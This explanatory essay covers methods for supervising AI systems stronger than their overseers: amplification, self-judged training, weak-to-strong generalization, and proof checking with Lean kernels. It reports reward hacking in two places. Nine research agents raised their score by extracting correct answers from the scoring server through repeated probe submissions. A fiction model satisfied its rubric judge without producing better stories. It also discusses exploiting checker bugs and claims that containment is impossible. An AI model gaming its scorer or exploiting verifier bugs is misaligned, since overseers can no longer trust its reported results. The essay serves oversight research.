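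Iterated amplification has no outside objective like the rules of Go, which determine who won each game. Christiano and colleagues describe the goal as implicit in how the person combines the answers, so the model also learns any mistakes the person makes in combining them.

### Do hard questions split into easy ones?

Christiano and colleagues tried the method on five artificial tasks, including the shuffling one. The model learned all five almost as quickly as models trained on the correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 demonstrations of how to split and combine questions, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. But a hand-written program did the splitting, and the researchers had chosen tasks that such a program could split. The program also received correct answers to its most basic questions, such as where a single shuffle puts an item. The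 experiment tested whether a model trained this way learns reliably once a good way of splitting questions is available, but not whether people can find one for ordinary questions.

Ought, a non-profit research group, studied that question under the name "factored cognition". In one experiment, programmers worked on a problem for ten minutes each and left notes for the next person. Ought later used language models in place of people. In *Iterated Decomposition* (2023), Reppert and colleagues had models answer questions about scientific papers in small steps. Accuracy at describing the placebo in a clinical trial rose from 25% to 65%, and accuracy on questions about language-processing papers rose from 38% to 69%. Part of the gain came from the researchers finding and rewriting the steps that failed.

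In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu and colleagues at OpenAI tried a much longer task. They trained a version of GPT-3 to summarize passages of a novel, then groups of those summaries, until it had one summary of the whole book. The people training it could judge each small step without reading the entire novel. On recent books, readers who knew the whole text gave 6 out of 7, the typical score for a human-written summary, to about 5% of the model's summaries, and 5 out of 7 to about 15%. Many of the rest read like lists of events. Current models can read a whole novel at once, so the scores are out of date, but splitting a task into parts raises a general difficulty. A detail in chapter two may matter only because of chapter thirty, and someone summarizing chapter two alone has no reason to keep it.

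Even when a task splits cleanly into steps, errors can accumulate. If every step has to be right and each is right 99% of the time, a chain of 100 steps succeeds about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰), and a chain of 1,000 almost never does. This estimate is too pessimistic for tasks where a later step can catch an earlier mistake, but it applies to many calculations.

Voting on each step can prevent this. If nine independent voters are each right 99% of the time, their majority is wrong about once in 80 million steps, and a chain of a million steps succeeds about 99% of the time. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) applied this to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between pegs. The system divided the task into minimal steps, had language models vote on each, and discarded suspicious responses to make shared errors less likely. It completed more than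 a million steps without an error. The puzzle suits this method very well because a simple rule determines every move. If all the voters made the same mistake on one step in a hundred, voting would not help, and the chain would again fail after about 100 steps.

### What training preserves

The last step of the loop can lose some of the accuracy gained by splitting questions. In the shuffling task, the model was always less accurate than the combination of person and copies it was imitating. Accuracy was also lower for questions that needed more levels of splitting, because each answer depended on several answers from the level below.

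In Go the loss was very large. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver et al., 2017) rated the full AlphaGo Zero at 5,185 Elo and its network without the search at only 3,055. By the usual formula, a player that far behind would expect to win about one game in 200,000. The loop still worked because each round only needed a network better than the previous one. Christiano and colleagues likewise argue that if a team of ten copies does just 10% better than one copy, the model still has something to learn from.

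Lost accuracy is easier to notice in Go, because a network that gets worse loses games. When the goal exists only in a person's judgement, a small departure from it in one round becomes part of the help the person relies on in the next.

### Learning from one's own filtered answers

A model can also run a loop without a person. It answers each question many times and judges its own answers, and developers then train it on the ones it accepted. This is Ashby's idea of selection, except that the generator also does the selecting. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines the generation-verification gap as the accuracy of the answers after filtering minus their accuracy before. If training reproduces the filtered answers to within an error of ε, one round raises accuracy by the gap, give or take ε.

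For example, suppose a model answers a question correctly in 60% of its attempts. When judging, it accepts 90% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. Out of 100 attempts it keeps 54 right answers and 12 wrong ones, so accuracy after filtering is about 82% and the gap is 22 points. If its errors in judging were independent each time, a second round would raise accuracy to about 93%. But if it always accepts the same wrong answers, a second round removes none of the remaining 12. The model has the same problem as a panel of judges with shared errors, because its mistakes in answering and in judging come from the same source.

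In Song and colleagues' experiments on school mathematics, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds for models with 7 billion to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The models' answers also became less varied, and a large number of attempts was less likely to include a correct one, possibly because the models had rejected correct answers that they rarely gave.

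Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, compared self-judged training with training on true labels. They used puzzles about people who always tell the truth or always lie, in which the solver has to work out who is who. These were the accuracies after one round of training:

| Parameters | Before training | Best result with own judgements | With true labels |
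|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 7.8% | 8.4% | 12.5% |
| 4 billion | 31.0% | 42.2% | 46.6% |
| 12 billion | 47.5% | 52.8% | 53.6% |

The largest model nearly closed the gap by revising its answers in response to its own criticism. The mid-sized model reached 44.8% after two rounds of training that moved from easier to harder puzzles, compared with 53.3% with true labels. Self-judged training made a single attempt more likely to succeed but hardly changed the chance that at least one of 32 attempts would. Qi and colleagues conclude that this training mostly makes models more confident in solutions they can already find. Gains on broader mathematics tests were small.

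The results for factual knowledge seem to conflict. Song and colleagues found a gap of less than one percentage point on trivia questions, whereas Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, found that models learn to recognize a fact before they can state it. They taught models invented facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease, and tested both abilities during training. A likely reason is that Davidson and colleagues supplied the answers to be checked, while the models in the trivia experiment checked their own and so could not select a correct answer they never produced. Recognition was also slow to change. After the researchers replaced a fact, models stated the new version but often accepted both as true, so their own filter might let the old one through.

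When there is no correct answer to check against, a model may learn to satisfy its judge instead of improving. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write fiction against a fixed list of criteria. Its scores kept rising, but an independent judge saw no consistent improvement in the stories. They then had a frozen copy of the original model compare pairs of stories on one criterion at a time. Every 100 training steps, they added a new criterion and gave it half the total weight. The stories improved for more than 1,000 steps, while other methods levelled off within a few hundred, and human readers preferred them to the original model's stories 70.5% of the time. The model had only 4 billion parameters, and it is not known how much more it could improve with the same frozen judge.

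Programs that rewrite their own methods also need a way to judge the results. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how Douglas Lenat's EURISKO modified its own problem-solving rules in the 1980s, but depended heavily on its user to interpret the results and remove unproductive rules. In *A Formulation of Recursive Self-Improvement and Its Possible Efficiency*, Wang (2018) simulated a system in which each program generates a possible successor, which replaces it if it has a better score. The score was the expected number of further steps to the best program. Even with about a million possible programs, the system found the best one quickly. But Wang had to calculate the scores beforehand, starting from the best program, and that took longer than trying every program.

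## Training a strong model on a weak model's labels

A model that judges its own answers stops improving when its mistakes in judging match its mistakes in answering. A separate teacher makes different mistakes, but a student stronger than its teacher may have nothing to learn from it except those mistakes. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI tested this by training large language models on labels from small ones. The small models stood in for people, who may have to supervise AI systems that outperform them.

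The experiment has three steps:

1. Train a small model on half of the examples for a task, using the correct answers. This model is the weak teacher.
2. Have the teacher label the other half, mistakes included, and train a large model, the student, on those labels.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its accuracy is the ceiling for the student.

The performance gap recovered (PGR) is the share of the gap between the teacher and the ceiling that the student closes:

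PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher).

One test used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, as the teacher. AlexNet identified 56.6% of the pictures correctly. A newer network scored 64.2% when trained on AlexNet's labels and 74.9% when trained on correct labels. Training on AlexNet's labels therefore closed 7.6 of the 18.3 points between the teacher and the network trained on correct labels, which is a performance gap recovered (PGR) of about 42%. A PGR of 0% means that the student is no better than its teacher, and 100% means that the weak labels worked as well as correct ones.

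### The results of 2023

The language models all came from GPT-4's family, and the largest used about ten million times as much computing power in pre-training as the smallest. Pre-training is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. On 22 language tasks, such as judging whether an answer to a science question is correct, students nearly always beat their teachers. PGR was above 20% even with very weak teachers, and often above 50% for the largest students.

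On chess puzzles, a student only somewhat larger than its teacher could recover more than 40% of the gap, but students of the smallest teachers recovered almost none of it. For a given teacher, larger students recovered a smaller share. Burns and colleagues got better results by training through intermediate sizes, with each model teaching a slightly larger one.

The weakest results were in reward modelling, where a model learns to predict which of two chatbot replies a person would prefer. Developers use such models to train chatbots, so this was the task closest to real supervision of AI. PGR was usually about 10% and almost never above 20%. It rose by 10 to 20 percentage points when the researchers first trained the student to predict the text of the conversations, without showing it which replies people preferred.

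On the language tasks, the biggest improvement came from adding a term that encourages the student to be confident in its own answers. Ordinary training penalises the student for departing from the teacher's label. The new version minimised

(1 − α) CE(student, teacher's label) + α CE(student, student's own verdict),

where CE is cross-entropy, a standard penalty for giving the target answer a low probability. The student's own verdict is its current probability turned into a definite yes or no. Suppose the student thinks "yes" is 90% likely and the teacher is certain of "no". Ordinary training pulls the student towards "no". If α is 0.75, the two terms together pull it towards a probability of 75% for "yes", so it keeps its opinion.

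For the largest students, α rose from 0 to 0.75 over the first fifth of training. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, the added term raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. It had little effect or did some harm when the student was not much larger than the teacher. The method also used the fact that the tasks had about as many "yes" answers as "no" answers, and a supervisor may not know the balance of answers for a new task.

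### Why the student doesn't just copy

Suppose a teacher gets 30% of its labels wrong at random. In any large group of similar examples, most of the labels are still right, so a student that learns one rule for the whole group will usually learn the right one. But if the teacher makes the same mistake on most of the group, the student will learn that mistake.

Burns and colleagues built teachers that used only some of the features available to the student, so that the student could reproduce every mistake. The students barely improved on their teachers. When the researchers replaced those mistakes with the same number of random ones, the students became much more accurate than their labels.

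The mistakes of real small models fall in between. Larger students agreed with them less often than smaller students did, although they had more capacity to copy. But when the gap between teacher and student was large, the student's accuracy often rose early in training and then fell, before the student had seen every example once. On the language tasks, stopping training when accuracy peaked would have raised PGR by about 15 points. The researchers called this "cheating", because finding the peak requires the correct answers.

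Pre-training also matters. A student pre-trained on a lot of text can already distinguish positive reviews from negative ones, for example, so a few thousand flawed labels may be enough to show that this is the intended distinction. To fit the teacher's particular mistakes, the student would have to learn something new.

### A guarantee based on disagreement

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that under certain conditions the student must beat its teacher by at least the amount by which the two disagree. They measure both error and disagreement as an average squared difference. The student chooses, from a class of possible functions, the one closest to the teacher's labels. If the class contains the truth and is convex, meaning that any weighted average of two functions in the class is also in it, then

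student's error ≤ teacher's error − disagreement between student and teacher.

If the teacher's error is 0.20 and the disagreement is 0.08, the student's error is at most 0.12.

The proof treats each function as a point and the class as a convex region, meaning that the straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it. The truth lies inside the region, the teacher may lie outside it, and the student is the point in the region nearest to the teacher. If the angle at the student between the lines to the teacher and to the truth were less than a right angle, a small step from the student towards the truth would stay inside the region and come closer to the teacher. That is impossible because the student is already the nearest point, so the angle is at least a right angle. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance from the teacher to the truth is then at least the sum of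 the squared distances from the student to each of them.

If the teacher also lies inside the region, the student copies it exactly, so their disagreement is zero and there is no gain. A student that can represent more functions therefore does not always do better.

Each of the conditions matters:

- **The class does not contain the truth.** The bound then needs extra terms that depend on the error of the best function in the class. Suppose that error is only 0.01. In the example above, the proof now guarantees only that the student's error is below about 0.32, which is worse than the teacher's 0.20. The student may still do well, but the theorem no longer promises it.
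- **The class is not convex.** Suppose it contains only two functions, the truth, which always outputs 0, and another that always outputs 1. A teacher that always outputs 0.6 has an error of 0.36. The student chooses the function that outputs 1, because it is closer to 0.6, and ends up with an error of 1.
- **The measure is not squared error.** If a teacher gets 20% of yes-or-no questions wrong and the student disagrees with it on 8%, the student's error rate could be as low as 12% or as high as 28%, depending on who is right when they disagree.
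- **The student sees a limited number of labels.** This adds further error terms, which shrink slowly as the number of labels grows.

*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to other measures of error, including cross-entropy, which suits questions with a fixed set of answers. For non-convex classes, the student combines several strong models, which adds an error term that shrinks to zero as the number of models grows.

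In Charikar and colleagues' experiments, which included predicting properties of molecules such as solubility, the strong model's gain over the weak model was close to the disagreement between them. This held even for three kinds of non-convex class. In one experiment, the researchers pre-trained a large and a small network on very little data. The small network learned more useful features, which made it the stronger model despite its size. The large network lost accuracy when it learned from the small one's labels.

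The inequality would be very useful to a supervisor who knew that the student's class contains the truth, because anyone can measure disagreement without knowing the right answers. A disagreement of 0.08 would then mean an improvement of at least 0.08, whatever the teacher's error was. But that condition is hard to establish without knowing the truth.

### How much of the teacher to learn

Later theory explains more precisely why stopping early helps. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) studies networks with a random, fixed first layer, so training adjusts only how the network combines that layer's outputs. A network with a wider first layer is stronger. The teacher is as accurate as its width allows, and the student is infinitely wide.

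One can split the teacher's output into separate patterns, each of which the student learns at its own rate. After training for time t, the student has absorbed a share

1 − e^(−ψt)

of a pattern whose rate is ψ. Suppose the true pattern has a rate of 1 and the teacher's spurious patterns have a rate of 0.01. At t = 5, the student has absorbed over 99% of the true pattern but only about 5% of the spurious ones. If training never stops, it absorbs everything and becomes identical to the teacher.

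Stopping early can reduce the student's error only so far. On a scale where always answering zero gives an error of 1, a teacher with an error of 0.20 produces the true pattern at 80% of its proper strength. The missing 20% contributes 0.2², or 0.04, to the error, and spurious patterns contribute the other 0.16. A student can filter out the spurious patterns, but it cannot detect that the true one is too weak, so its error can't fall below 0.04. Oliveira and Paquette show that the student's error is never less than the square of the teacher's, and that for a target with a single level of complexity, a well-chosen stopping time brings it down to that order. Their formulas, which they checked against simulations, approximate the networks' behaviour. If a target mixes simple and complex patterns, each may need a different stopping time, and the gain can then be smaller.

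Limiting the number of labels can have the same effect as limiting the training time. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, gave teacher and student the same abilities and training method, and ran training to completion. The student could still outperform the teacher if the number of teacher-labelled examples was within a certain range. The student missed much of the truth with too few examples and reproduced the teacher's errors with too many. They cite large experiments on language models in which adding more teacher labels eventually removed the student's advantage.

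None of these simple networks had any pre-training, so weak-to-strong learning does not always require it, though harder tasks may. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, analysed a student that has to find one hidden direction in data with very many dimensions. If the student starts from a random direction, it makes almost no progress even with correct labels. If pre-training has brought it close enough, weak labels move it closer until the teacher's bias stops it. Their proof covers only starting points within a few degrees of the right direction, though in simulations about 50 degrees was sometimes close enough. They also tested hundreds of versions of the Pythia and OLMo language models, saved at different stages of pre-training. Only the later versions beat their teachers, and the change was fairly abrupt.

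The best teacher is the one that passes on the least error to the student, and this is not always the most accurate teacher. Suppose one teacher has an error of 0.20, of which 0.15 consists of patterns that the student cannot represent. The student ends up with an error of 0.05. Another teacher has an error of only 0.10, but the student can represent all of it and inherits it in full, so it ends up with twice the error it would get from the less accurate teacher.

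Li and Cai (2026) prove in *Accuracy Is Not Value* that deciding whether to train on a teacher's labels can require some correct labels. They describe two situations in which the teachers, students and unlabelled data are identical but the truth differs. Training on a certain teacher's labels helps in one and does harm in the other, and a supervisor cannot tell which situation they are in from any amount of unlabelled data. A small number of correct labels can be enough to tell, and the number needed depends on how the possible students differ rather than on their size. These results cover students whose output depends linearly on their training labels, which is not true of a fully retrained language model.

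### Nine agents work on the problem

By 2026 language models were doing research on weak-to-strong training themselves. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reports one such experiment, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. The teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, with half a billion parameters, and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, with 4 billion. The task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred. Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23.

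The researchers then gave the problem to nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents. Each agent could write and run code, share its findings with the others, and submit predictions to a server that returned a PGR. In five days, the agents reached a PGR of 0.97, after 800 combined hours of work that cost about $18,000. The researchers had given each agent a different, rather vague starting direction. Without these directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and reached only about three times the human score.

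Several of the agents' methods rely heavily on what the student has already learned. One, which scored 0.93, searched the student's internal activity for a signal that favored the same reply whichever came first. It gave more weight to the teacher's labels that matched this signal.

Another method, which scored 0.78, estimated how likely the teacher was to be wrong on each example and combined this with the student's prediction using Bayes' rule. Suppose the student gives reply A an 80% probability of being preferred, the teacher labels B as preferred, and the teacher is right 60% of the time on similar examples. The probability of A is then 0.8 × 0.4 / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6), or about 73%, so the method favours A despite the teacher's label. If the teacher were right 95% of the time, the probability of A would fall to about 17%.

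Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports mixed results from applying the two best methods to new tasks. The best method recovered 0.94 of the gap in checking mathematics but only 0.47 in checking code, which was still twice the human result. The second-best recovered 0.75 in mathematics but made the student worse at code. It relied on the student's predictions before training, which were much less reliable on code.

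The researchers also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4, using the systems Anthropic uses to train its products, but the gain was half a point, within the noise. The Decoder put this failure in the headline of *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*. Both that article and Anthropic's summary describe the method as the agents' best, but Wen and colleagues identify it as the one based on Bayes' rule. They found that the untrained Sonnet model's preferences between replies were too weak to correct the labels. As the arithmetic above shows, a student whose preferences are close to 50–50 will follow the teacher. They tried only one simple way of eliciting these preferences and suspect that a better one would help.

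The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem:

- In mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, and ignored the teacher.
- In coding, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. They also worked out which programs came from the same language model, and which models tended to be right.
- Some trained many copies of a model from different random starting points, kept the one with the best score, and used it to train the next.
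- Some extracted correct answers from the scoring server. They changed a single prediction, submitted the whole set again and saw whether the score went up.

The researchers had not foreseen these tricks. They removed the entries they caught and tried to block the tricks, but new ones appeared. Some of the shortcuts also worked on separate test questions that were meant to be harder or different. The agents could submit as often as they liked, so the 0.97 is the best of many attempts on the same test and probably overstates how well the method works. The scores on mathematics and code are better evidence, because the researchers applied the same methods there without letting the agents redesign them.

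### People in the teacher's place

Someone supervising a system that is better at the task than any human cannot calculate a PGR, because they lack the correct answers needed to score the student and train the ceiling model. The nine agents made progress because a server with the correct answers reported after each attempt whether they had improved.

Researchers can reply that they need correct answers only while developing a method, and can then use it on questions without known answers. Burns and colleagues took some care over this, keeping GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks out of their experiments until they had settled on their methods. But the results from April 2026 show that a method can recover nearly everything on one task and do harm on another. Li and Cai's work suggests checking a new task with a few correct labels, which people can sometimes get at great expense or by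 waiting to see what happens.

PGR also gives the teacher credit for what the student could do anyway. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) tested students on multiple-choice questions before and after training. The teachers, from the same two model families, scored 43.1% (OLMo) and 52.6% (Qwen).

| Labels used to train the student | OLMo 2, 13 billion parameters | Qwen3, 14 billion parameters |
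|---|---|---|
| None | 73.8% | 79.4% |
| Random selection of the teacher's labels | 74.7% | 86.0% |
| Teacher's labels that a filter trusted most | 80.9% | 87.1% |
| Correct labels | 81.2% | 87.0% |

With randomly selected labels, the OLMo student has a PGR of 83%, but it would have had a PGR of 81% without any training. Uzunoğlu and colleagues therefore measure improvement from the student's own starting point. By that measure, weak labels produced only 12% of the improvement that correct labels did. In Burns and colleagues' chess experiments, some students trained by very weak teachers did worse than the same models without any training.

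Burns and colleagues expected the supervisor to bring out knowledge the strong model already had, not to teach it new abilities. They argue, for example, that a model able to write complicated code probably also knows whether the code does what the user asked. This approach can only work for things the model has already learned. Bringing out that knowledge may also be easier in these experiments than in future, because the models' training text probably included questions much like those in the tests, whereas no human text would show how to answer questions beyond human ability. The AlexNet experiment partly reduces this worry, because its students had learned from pictures without any labels and still recovered 42% to 58% of the gap.

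The most serious objection, which Burns and colleagues raise themselves, concerns people's systematic mistakes. Suppose reviewers tend to approve of code with tidy comments, whether or not it works. A student can fit their labels better by learning what reviewers approve of than by learning what works, and with enough labels ordinary training will favour the better fit. Large language models are also likely to be very good at predicting human judgements, since they learn from human writing. The students in the 2023 experiments had no such practice at imitating small language models, so their failure to copy their teachers' mistakes may be weak evidence about whether they would copy ours.

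The confidence term offers some protection against errors in the weak model's labels, because it lets the student keep a prediction that the labels contradict. But the student will also keep its confident mistakes, even when the labels are correct.

A more selective approach is to train the student only on the labels most likely to be correct. Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained a small network to predict, from the teacher's internal activity, whether each of its labels was correct. They trained this filter on one set of multiple-choice questions with known answers, then used it to select labels on other sets. About 98% of the selected labels were correct, and students trained on them did about as well as students trained on correct labels, as the table shows. The approach also helped in mathematics, where the teacher solved only about 4% of the test problems. Its student improved from 10.9%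 to 22.0%, compared with 22.9% for a student trained on correct labels.

The filter got worse when the form of the task changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess. It also needs access to the teacher's internal activity, which nobody can read in the same way in a human supervisor. The teacher's stated confidence was a poor substitute in the same mathematics test, where choosing the labels with the highest stated confidence gave 18.7%, slightly worse than the 19.6% from a random selection. People may judge their own reliability better than a small language model does, but someone would have to show that this holds for questions nobody can check.

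Supervisors can also try to produce better labels, for instance by having two strong models argue before a weaker judge decides. This would leave the student fewer mistakes to copy. But even if weak-to-strong training worked perfectly, each answer in which the student corrected the teacher would look wrong to the teacher. If the teacher could tell which disagreements were corrections, it could have used that ability to improve the labels.

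## Checking an answer compared with finding one

A teacher may be unable to tell a stronger student's corrections from its mistakes. But for some questions, checking an answer is so easy that the difference in ability hardly matters.

In 1874 the economist William Stanley Jevons asked his readers which two numbers multiply to give 8,616,460,799, and thought it unlikely that anyone else would ever know. Trying each prime number in turn would take about 8,700 divisions, or 145 hours at one a minute. The answer is 89,681 and 96,079, which a reader can confirm with a single multiplication.

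Jevons's puzzle was easier than he thought. He knew of no shortcut and took that as proof that none existed, but Pierre de Fermat had found one two centuries earlier. Fermat's method looks for a square that exceeds the target by another square. Here 92,880² exceeds the target by 3,199², so the factors are 92,880 − 3,199 and 92,880 + 3,199. A search that starts from the smallest square above the target succeeds on the 56th try. The method is this fast only because the two factors are close together.

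Larger numbers have proved much harder to factor. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (Cook, 2024) gives the example of the product of two 1,000-digit primes. Recovering the primes is practically impossible, but checking them takes a split second, and much of the internet's security depends on this difference.

### P, NP and PSPACE

The theory of computation sorts problems by how the work grows with the length of the question.

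**P** contains the problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input. Multiplication is in P, since the school method takes about n² steps for two n-digit numbers.

**NP** contains the yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. One example is "Does 8,616,460,799 have a factor between 1 and 90,000?", for which 89,681 is a certificate. Sudoku, an example from Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, is another if we allow grids of any size. A completed grid shows that the puzzle has a solution. Nobody knows of a kind of certificate that would always let a computer quickly check that a puzzle has no solution.

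**PSPACE** contains the problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, with no limit on time. It includes all of NP, because a computer can try every possible certificate one at a time, reusing the same memory. It also includes questions that don't seem to have short certificates, such as whether the first player in a board game can force a win within a set number of moves. Winning one game doesn't prove that the player can force a win, because the opponent might have defended better. If the opponent has ten choices at each of twenty turns, a complete strategy has to cover 10²⁰ lines of play. That is too many for any verifier to read, though a verifier that can question the prover may not have to.

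Every problem in P is also in NP, since a computer can ignore the certificate and solve the problem itself. If P and NP were equal, answers that are quick to check would always be quick to find, at least in this theoretical sense. Most researchers believe that P and NP differ, but nobody has proved this, or even shown that P differs from PSPACE. The general claim that finding is harder than checking is therefore a conjecture. Even if someone proved it, factorisation might still turn out to be easy.

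Mathematics also fits the pattern. If the question is whether a statement has a proof of at most a million symbols, the proof is the certificate. In a 1956 letter to von Neumann, Gödel pointed out that a fast method for answering such questions would let machines replace mathematicians' reasoning about yes-or-no problems. In September 2026, a reader of the blog Computational Complexity (2026) suggested that the proof about P and NP might be a very long series of characters for a computer to check, with nothing very surprising in it.

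### What Rice's theorem rules out

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice published a theorem about checking whole programs rather than single answers. If some programs have a given property in what they output and others don't, no procedure can decide correctly, for every program, whether it has that property.

No checker can tell, for every program, whether it will ever print the word "attack". Suppose one could. Take any program p and write a new one that runs p with its output switched off, then prints "attack". The new program prints the word exactly when p finishes, so the checker could tell us whether any given program finishes. Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this. If such a procedure existed, someone could write a program that applies it to the program's own code and then does the opposite of what it predicts.

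More computing power doesn't get around Rice's theorem, so the theorem gives no special reason to doubt a *weaker* checker. It also leaves a great deal open, because it applies only to a procedure that has to give the right verdict on every program. Suppose an engineer writes a program that collects all its output in one place, and a last step prints the text only if it doesn't contain "attack". Anyone who understands that step, and can see that there is no other route to the printer, can be certain that the program never prints "attack", even if the rest is a search that nobody can follow. A checker that approves programs built this way and rejects all others is sound. It rejects many harmless programs too, and by Rice's theorem any sound checker that always gives a verdict has to reject some.

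The same approach can work for programs that change themselves. *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) describes a design in which an untrusted proposer, perhaps a language model, submits each change with a proof that the system will still do everything it did before. A small trusted gate checks the proof. In Amin's demonstration, the gate accepted a change that gave a meaning to a list of bare numbers, so that "2 3 4" produced 24, while adding 1 and 2 still produced 3. It rejected a change that would have doubled every result, because no valid proof for it exists.

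Some papers nevertheless draw sweeping conclusions from computability. *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021), by Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues, uses a construction much like the one above, with a program that runs an arbitrary computation and then harms people. Because nobody can decide in general whether the computation will finish, nobody can decide whether the harm will follow. The paper infers that total containment of a superintelligence, which could run any program, is impossible in principle. The 2026 paper on the unverifiability of AGI alignment makes a related argument about supervisors that belong to a strictly weaker class.

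The mathematics is right, but it shows only that no test can correctly sort every program into harmful or harmless. A supervisor can still stop every harmful program if it is willing to stop some harmless ones too. The result also doesn't show that any particular powerful system is impossible to check.

Developers train today's models instead of writing them alongside a proof, so the models come without a certificate. This is a serious difficulty, but it has little to do with computability. A neural network computes one output in a fixed number of steps, so the computation is certain to finish. Whether a computation will finish becomes a question once a model can run without a step limit or write and run its own programs.

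Strictly speaking, Rice's theorem doesn't apply to real computers, because they have finite memory and one could in principle examine every state. This is infeasible in practice, because even a machine with 300 bits of memory has more possible states than there are atoms in the observable universe.

### Proof assistants and their kernels

A proof assistant is a program that helps people write proofs and checks them down to the basic rules of logic. For a long time, people had to write these proofs in full detail themselves. Thomas Hales led a project to do this for the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) estimates that the project took about 20 work-years and produced about 500,000 lines.

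Lean, the proof assistant most popular with mathematicians, relies on a small component called the kernel to check proofs. A person or an AI system writes a proof in a fairly convenient language, a much larger component called the elaborator expands it into elementary steps, and the kernel checks each step. Nobody has to trust the elaborator or the proof's author, because the kernel should reject a bad step wherever it came from. Other proof assistants get the same protection differently. *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026) describes Robin Milner's design from half a century ago, in which theorems are a protected data type that only the kernel's rules of inference can create. Such a system doesn't need to store the proof afterwards.

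The people who run the kernel don't need to be able to find the proof or even read it. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was 129 pages long, and experts spent months checking it. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude, working largely on its own, wrote a complete Lean proof in 11 days. The Lean proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Someone who read a line every five seconds, for 2,000 hours a year, would finish in nine years.

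Even the mechanical check needs computing resources. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London reports that he ran out of memory when he tried to compile the 13 million lines of code, and succeeded only after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He ran the code in a sandbox because AI-written code could in theory delete his files.

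The kernel is itself a program and can have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that he had produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and keep halving it when it is even, and tripling it and adding one when it is odd, you will always reach 1. The disproof was invalid, but the kernel accepted it. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the kernel had failed to check one part of a certain kind of definition. This made it possible to prove a contradiction, and any statement can be proved from a contradiction. The Lean team had a fix ready an hour after someone reported the bug.

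The disproof also passed nanoda, an independent checker, because the version in use had a different bug. Paulson wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that got past a proof assistant's kernel. Two days later, de Moura reported that a search using a security-focused AI system had found several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. So a second checker helps, but less than one might expect from its independence. A chance error is unlikely to get past both programs, but a capable prover can look for a proof that exploits bugs in both.

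Breitner (2026) reports in *Riemann con leche* not having seen an AI agent so far try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone asked it to. When an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November 2026, mathematicians tested it with Breitner's new checker, con-leche, which is itself formally verified. According to de Moura (2026) in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, a single Lean command now rechecks a proof with five different kernels.

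### Hundreds of manuscripts at once

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 AI-written manuscripts on 372 open problems in mathematics. About 45% came with some Lean code, by Xena's count. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that 42% had a complete Lean certificate.

OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. None of the three had Lean code. A tired reader can easily miss a wrong sign, but Lean's kernel would have rejected that step. By 10 October, 14 other proofs had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics.

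A certificate shows only that the formal statement has been proved, and at that date nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Xena gives the example of a plausible Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that doesn't require the numbers to be positive. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false and cannot be proved. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is worse. For example, subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so the kernel will accept a proof that 3 − 5 = 0.

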